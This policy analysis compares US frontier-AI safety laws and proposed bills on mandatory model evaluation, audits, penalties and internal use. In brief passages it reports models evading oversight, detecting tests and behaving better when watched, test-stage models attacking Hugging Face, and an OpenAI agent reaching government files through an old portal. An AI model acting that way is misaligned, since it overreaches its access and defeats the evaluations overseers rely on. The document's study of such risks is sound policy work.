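The three state laws apply to developers of frontier models, which California defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. The heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires a particular test or sets a pass mark.

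| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results by release | Closely follows California | Closely follows California |
| Outside audit | None, but the summary must state how far outside evaluators took part | None | Every year, by an independent third party |
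| Internal use | The framework must cover it, and the state receives regular summaries of any risk assessments | Closely follows California | Closely follows California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A large developer must explain how it decides whether a model has abilities that could pose such a risk, how it reviews the results before deployment, and how it uses outside assessors. It must then follow the procedures it describes. By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments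 and their results. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive information, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* explains.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of the law makes mandatory what big companies already claimed to do. This changes the legal status of the frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit, because a large developer that ignores its framework can now owe California up to $1 million in penalties. It can still loosen the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

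SB 53 also covers models before their public release. The framework must address the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades human oversight, and the company must review its assessments before using a model extensively. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks, though it may have little to send if it has made none.

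New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amended law, signed in March 2026, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". But New York's law adds an oversight office, which could give the state more capacity to question developers.

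The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Parts of it take effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and that a company can comply by meeting substantially equivalent federal requirements if Congress enacts them.

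The audit is the strongest outside check in any of the three laws, but it only confirms that companies comply "with their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. If a company's framework promises two days of tests for cyberattacks, the auditor checks that the two days of tests took place. Judging whether two days was enough would require a standard from outside the framework.

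The penalties are also small for companies of this size. In the earlier example, a developer that expected to bear a tenth of the harm would test only if it faced an expected penalty of at least $2 million. A single $1 million fine would not be enough, even if the state were certain to detect the violation. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a public finding would damage the company's reputation. The state laws seem to rely more on publicity than on fines.

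### The case for disclosure first

Supporters call this approach "trust but verify", a phrase that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied to the field before the legislature passed SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues develop the argument in their Carnegie report of November 2026. They argue that AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in poor methods, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Because companies know the most about how to test their models, they argue, the state should let companies design their own practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the power to check it. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules.

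The history of AI testing gives this some support, because hacking tests have quickly become outdated and a fixed test such as China's question bank can miss newer dangers. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to US securities law, which requires companies to disclose their risks without prescribing which risks they take.

Shareholders, however, bear the losses they read about in a company's disclosures. Most victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon would not be the AI developer's customers, so disclosure would have to work through journalists, researchers, employees or officials who can embarrass or sue the company.

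Polinsky and Shavell's model implies that compulsory disclosure can even reduce optional testing. A developer may also comply by truthfully reporting that it tested very little. SB 53 limits a developer's freedom to do this in two ways. The developer must follow its own framework, so it cannot quietly drop a test it has promised. Its report must also state how far outsiders took part, which makes a lack of outside testing visible. Silence was much more ambiguous under New York City's law on hiring tools. But SB 53 does not stop a developer from writing a modest framework.

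Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The organisation quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

In the Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. They regard SB 53 as a first step. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, though both finished their work on the report beforehand. European campaigners have a similar worry about the AI Act, even though it requires tests. In an open letter that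 Uuk summarises, they point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

### Has testing changed?

Outside China, there is very little evidence that these laws have changed how companies test. No published study compares developers' tests before and after the EU's duties or SB 53 took effect. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so any effect so far could come only from companies preparing for them.

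It is hard to tell from individual events whether these laws changed what companies did. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use came weeks after SB 53 took effect. SB 53 requires companies to describe decisions of this kind, but Anthropic may have held the review for its own reasons. OpenAI announced safer test environments on August 26, two days after the AI Office sent its first requests. That was too soon for the requests to explain the changes, and OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's refusal in September to let Britain's AISI test Mythos 5.1 shows that a European duty to involve outside evaluators does not guarantee that any particular evaluator gets access.

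The AI Office probably knows more than the public does, because it can compare Model Reports across companies and see how long each one spent on testing and whom it invited. The code asks developers to publish only summaries of these reports, and only where necessary, so outsiders may wait a long time to learn this.

Researchers could start by repeating Wang and colleagues' scoring of what companies publish about their tests. A higher score now would be hard to interpret, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish results they might previously have kept private. To detect a change in the testing itself, researchers would need details that existed before the laws did, such as the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, or the hours outside testers spent on it.

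## What would the proposals for mandatory evaluation change?

In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, outside testers still need a company's consent to see an unreleased model. Proposals from 2026 would remove that requirement, and a few would also let a government stop a release. None had become law by early December.

### The bills and model laws

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has sponsored two bills that would make developers hand over models before release. The earlier one, from July 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) at least 21 days with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and details of how it runs. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists a fine of at least $100,000 for each day a developer kept a model on the market without complying. The text from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026)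 covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. The NSA would only offer guidance. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the developer would not need the agency's approval or have to fix the problems it found.

Warner's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and lengthen the access period to 45 days. On September 29 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

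Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced models would have to take part and supply code and weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model, and would owe at least $1 million a day if it deployed the model anyway. In September 2026 the two senators pressed for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

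Cruz has been negotiating a different bill with John Thune, the majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge that decision in court. The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. By late September the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October the Commerce Committee's top Democrat announced her own framework (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

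The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies mainly on disclosure and audits but also contains an emergency power. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that a developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, register, and hire an independent auditor every year.

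The most detailed testing duty comes from Massachusetts, where the Senate attached AI rules to a $575 million economic development package in July. The evaluation clause in *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would make large developers hire independent evaluators at least every 120 days.

Australia's government has proposed a law that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, links the proposal to an incident in which an OpenAI agent reached government files through an old Medicare data portal. Campaigners have written model laws for legislators to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on December 4, would require independent tests before anyone used or deployed a covered system and would ban the most dangerous systems. OpenAI has called for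 mandatory testing by CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework built on that idea, in which CAISI could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

In the table, a dash marks a point left out of the comparison.

| Proposal | Who tests, and who pays | Timing and access | Who could stop a release | Minimum penalty | Internal use | Status in December 2026 |
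|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's July bill | NSA, at public expense | Weights and running details, 21 days before release | Nobody | $100,000 a day | Not covered before a commercial release | Pending |
| Warner's 45-day bill | Government, with a new AI Safety Board | The model, 45 days before release | – | – | – | Blocked on September 29 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, at public expense | Code and weights on request, before deployment | Nobody, if the developer takes part | $1 million a day | – | Pending, without a vote |
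| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft | In dispute | In dispute | The government, subject to the courts | – | – | Stalled |
| Massachusetts clause | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Most capable models and unredacted documents, every 120 days | Nobody | – | Covered for the most capable models | In negotiation between the chambers |
| Australian proposal | Independent evaluators | – | – | – | – | Not passed |
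| Future of Life Institute's model act | Independent testers | Before use or deployment | The most dangerous systems are illegal | – | Covered, since tests precede use | Model text only |
| Mandatory CAISI testing | CAISI, at public expense | Before release, with a deadline | Nobody | – | – | Proposal only |

In the earlier example, a test cost $5 million. A developer that withheld its model from the NSA would owe that much in fines after 50 days on the market at the minimum rate, and after 5 days under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Officials would catch nearly every refusal, because they would know immediately that a model had not arrived. But both fines punish only withholding the model, so they would not apply to a developer that submitted its model and then released it with a fault that testers had found.

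### One release under two rules

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0, lets its staff use it immediately and plans a public release on day 60. The model has a flaw that lets users get past its safeguards against hacking requests. The developer last had an independent evaluation 30 days before training ended. Suppose also that the government's testers need 20 working days, the time the EU's code of practice suggests for most tests, and that a repair takes ten days.

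| Day | Under the 45-day bill | Under the Massachusetts clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff start using the model, and the government has no access yet | Staff start using the model, and the next evaluation is due by day 90 |
| 15 | Government testers receive the model | No event |
| 43 | Testers finish and report the flaw | No event |
| 53 | The developer returns a repaired version | No event |
| 60 | Release, after seven days of retesting | Release, with no outside evaluation of this model |
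| 90 | No event | Evaluators examine the model and report the flaw to the developer |
| 120 | No event | The public version of the report is due |

The 45-day bill gives testers a good chance of finding the flaw in time, but the flaw can still reach the public. Testers may miss it, since 20 working days is much less than the roughly three months that AISI spent attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards. The repair may introduce another flaw that seven days of retesting do not reveal. The developer may also add tools to the model between day 15 and day 60, and early tests can miss flaws in the finished product, as CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent did.

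What happens on day 60 depends on the board's authority. If the board can only advise, as the NSA could under Warner's July bill, the developer can still release the model with a flaw that both know about. The developer's lawyers would have reason to object to the release, because the government's report would be damaging evidence in a later lawsuit. But a developer that expected to bear very little of the harm might release the model anyway.

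Under the Massachusetts clause, whether evaluators see a model before its release depends largely on timing. If the evaluation had fallen on day 30 instead of day 90, evaluators would have seen the model, because the clause gives them access to a developer's most capable models. If release dates fell at random within the 120-day cycle, an evaluation would land in the 60 days before release about half the time. But developers choose when to release and when to hold evaluations. The clause limits the gap between evaluations and requires a developer to hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report, but it ties neither requirement to a release, so a developer could hold its evaluation the week before it finished a new model and still comply.

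Even an evaluation on day 30 would not stop the release. The evaluator would have up to 30 days to publish its findings, so the report might come out on the same day as the model. Customers, journalists and plaintiffs would then know about the flaw, and the developer would be aware of this.

The comparison reverses after release, because the government's 45 days are over, while evaluators in Massachusetts return within four months and can examine the product in its current form. They must also judge whether the developer's risk report is complete and rigorously reasoned, and whether the developer has redacted too much. They could learn little of this by testing the model alone.

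### Should anyone be able to stop a release?

If officials do nothing, a model can go on sale under a law that only lets them block it, but not under one that requires approval first. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* of 2025 proposed requiring approval, with permits based on independent private audits.

Drug approval is the usual precedent. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. Carpenter and Ezell see several ways in which frontier AI fits this model poorly, and they doubt that AI regulators can simply copy it.

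One problem is that the product is hard to define. A drug company sells the same pill it tested, but an AI developer may change a model's instructions, tools and safeguards every few weeks. Requiring approval for every change would delay urgent repairs, while requiring it for none could soon leave people using a version that has little in common with the approved one.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the harms are deeply uncertain. Researchers running a drug trial can count heart attacks among patients who took the drug and those who did not. Nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model might do, or knows how likely each item is, so an official would struggle to say which experiments were enough. The harm may also spread to people who never used the product. Several companies may share responsibility, for example when one trains a model, another adapts it and a third connects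 it to a hospital's records.

These objections apply to simply copying drug regulation. Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI rules, could overcome some of them. A narrower approval requirement would avoid some of the problems even now. Officials could require approval only for models that reach a stated level of ability in hacking or biology, and let developers make safety fixes without prior approval and report them afterwards. They could also approve a release in stages, starting with a small group of users, much as Anthropic did voluntarily with Mythos Preview. The uncertainty would remain, but it is just as much a problem for a developer deciding alone.

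If models need official approval before release, an administration that has quarrelled with a developer could also find reasons to delay its next model. The Senate draft would let the developer sue, but a lawsuit takes months, and by the time the developer won, a rival's newer model could have made its own obsolete. Published criteria and a written decision within a fixed time would protect developers better, because an official who departed from them would have to explain why.

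Delay is the objection that affects companies most directly. If a law made every developer wait, a careful developer would keep most of the sales it would otherwise lose to a faster rival, which is an advantage over a voluntary promise. Customers would still have to wait, however, and a US law could not make a foreign developer wait before selling its model elsewhere.

### Who would do the work?

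If a developer may release its model once the deadline for testing passes, a slow official can't hold up the release, but whether the model gets tested depends on the official's budget. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that mandatory CAISI testing would be effective only if CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release.

By May 2026 CAISI had been completing about two evaluations a month. If six developers each released a covered model every two months, CAISI would have three to evaluate each month. If evaluations had a deadline and CAISI got no extra staff, one model in three could go on sale unevaluated, and developers that expected this would have less reason to test thoroughly themselves. Without a deadline, the queue would grow by one model a month.

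Money could solve part of the problem. An earlier House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget, according to the Institute for Law & AI. CAISI would also have overseen private verification organisations that audited developers. But the agency would still have to compete with AI companies for the same few specialists. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual, which would weaken any regime that relies on test results.

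In Massachusetts, mandatory evaluations could begin before the state has set standards for them. Evaluations of the largest existing developers would start on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to publish qualifications for evaluators. Until then, evaluators would largely decide for themselves what a competent evaluation looked like.

### Who should choose and pay private evaluators?

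Private firms can hire faster than a government, and different firms can specialise in different dangers. But a company usually picks the firm that judges it. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers who want mandatory audits were still learning about the pitfalls.

The best evidence on how to avoid this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported them to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that covered 473 plants.

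About half the plants kept the old system, in which they chose and paid their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, which is called back-checking. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

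Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors therefore wrongly reported at least 52% of plants as within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the worst polluters cutting the most. The drop in pollution is the most important finding for AI because it shows that honest reports changed what firms did. The plants had reason to respond, since Gujarat's regulator could punish or even close them.

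Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not tell how much each contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have achieved less. Pollution is also easier to measure than a dangerous ability, because a second reading from the same chimney shows whether the first was plausible. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a second evaluator who repeated a sample of the tests on the same version of the model with the same computing power, so that an official could ask about any large difference between the results.

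The Massachusetts clause adopts only some of these protections. It bars a developer from making payment depend on the result, and it requires the evaluator to tell the attorney general about its funding and its other work for the developer. But the developer still chooses the evaluator and may pay it at market rates unless the state finds another source of money. The clause also bars an evaluator from depending financially on the developer, a condition that a young firm with only two or three large clients would struggle to meet. It does not include random assignment or back-checks, although the attorney general could fund evaluators from a common pool.

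*Both eyes open*, a theoretical study by Bova and colleagues (2023), explores what happens when private regulators compete for AI companies' business. In the model, the government sets the safety target, companies buy inspections from private regulators, and each regulator decides whether to invest in detecting unsafe conduct. Bova and colleagues warn that paying regulators a bounty for every violation they catch can defeat its own purpose.

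To see why, suppose thorough inspection costs a regulator 2 and the bounty for catching a violator is 10. Companies learn how thorough each regulator is. A thorough regulator's clients follow the rules, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 2. A careless regulator's clients break the rules, but it doesn't notice, so it earns and spends nothing. The careless regulator does better, and thorough ones gradually disappear.

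Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe conduct they should have caught. With a payment of 10, the thorough regulator now keeps 8. The careless one keeps nothing if the government always discovers its failures, but if the government discovers only one in ten, it keeps 9 on average, again more than the thorough one. In this example the government must uncover more than a fifth of the failures, so it still needs competent inspectors to check the private ones.

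Massachusetts could make the mistake described in the model. The attorney general may rate evaluators partly on their record of "identifying material risks or deficiencies", which would penalise an evaluator whose clients had become careful. The ratings may also take account of feedback from frontier developers, who are unlikely to praise an evaluator that gave them a bad report.

### Testing before internal use

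A rule that sets its deadline by counting back from public release does not account for the weeks or months when only the developer's staff use the model. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so such a rule might never have applied to them. Warner's July bill has the same gap, because its 21 days are counted back from the date the model enters commerce.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate in September to require more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". The Future of Life Institute's model act would also require testing before use.

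Developers can object that testing a model requires running it, and that researchers must try out many intermediate versions during training. Requiring an outside evaluation of each version would nearly halt research. Legislators could meet this objection by treating contained experiments differently from wide internal use. Staff could run early versions in an isolated environment without outside testing, which would become compulsory before the model received internet access, worked on the company's own code or reached a large number of employees. Inspectors would then need to check that the environment was in fact isolated.

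Massachusetts would instead require a developer's risk report to include any model in internal use whose abilities materially exceed those of the developer's released models. Evaluators would get access to the most capable ones, and would also have to assess whether models can automate AI research, a danger that begins inside the company. But the risk report would not have to cover an internal model that is no more capable than the public one, even if staff have removed its safeguards. The developer would also judge whether the difference in ability is material, at least until an evaluator disagrees.

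Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a "kill switch" bill for AI models already causing trouble. It would let regulators slow a model down, limit access to it or order a complete shutdown, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. These powers could limit the damage from an escaped experiment, but only after someone noticed the escape.

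### Federal law and the states

A federal law could also reduce compulsory testing. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have stopped states from requiring tests before release (Insurance Journal, 2026). Their later FRONTIER Act limits state law more narrowly, but the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress overrode state laws and imposed only a weak testing requirement of its own, the Massachusetts evaluations could end soon after they began.

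Companies say that separate state rules would be confusing. OpenAI made this argument about the Massachusetts proposal in August (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*), while Anthropic broke with Google and OpenAI over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The objection is somewhat persuasive for paperwork, since each state could require a different report on the same model. It is less persuasive for the tests themselves, because one thorough evaluation could satisfy several states if their laws accepted each other's evaluators. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants Congress to set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

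### Which proposals resemble a bank examination?

Lenders told Black and colleagues that they tested because examiners came regularly and asked to see the results. Most of the federal proposals would instead bring officials in when a developer is about to release a model. Officials would easily notice a missed test, but they would see the finished model for only a few weeks and might learn little about how the company had tested it or what its staff had argued about.

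The Senate draft might allow something close to routine inspection. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Annual requests to every large developer would work much like an examiner's letters to lenders, while requests made only after an accident would be investigations. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could also allow routine inspection, because it includes a power to obtain code and weights on request.

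The FRONTIER Act would require audits every year, whether or not anyone suspected a breach. The Massachusetts proposal would require evaluations every four months as well as an annual audit, the most frequent checks of any of the proposals. A new California bill, the Assure Act, would put auditors closest to the work. It would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to model development, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Examiners have long worked on the premises of large banks, and METR has tried a similar arrangement at Anthropic.

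Private firms would do the evaluations and, unlike bank examiners, could not order a company to change anything. Under the Massachusetts proposal, the evaluator would see the unredacted records, while the attorney general would receive a redacted copy of the audit. An evaluator that found a serious flaw could publish it, but someone with authority over the developer would have to read the report and act on it to force a change.

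The Massachusetts clause may never become law. The House version of the economic development bill contains no AI provisions, and negotiators had not agreed on a joint text by early December. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass a joint text by January 5, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The federal bills expire on January 3, when the current Congress ends, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.
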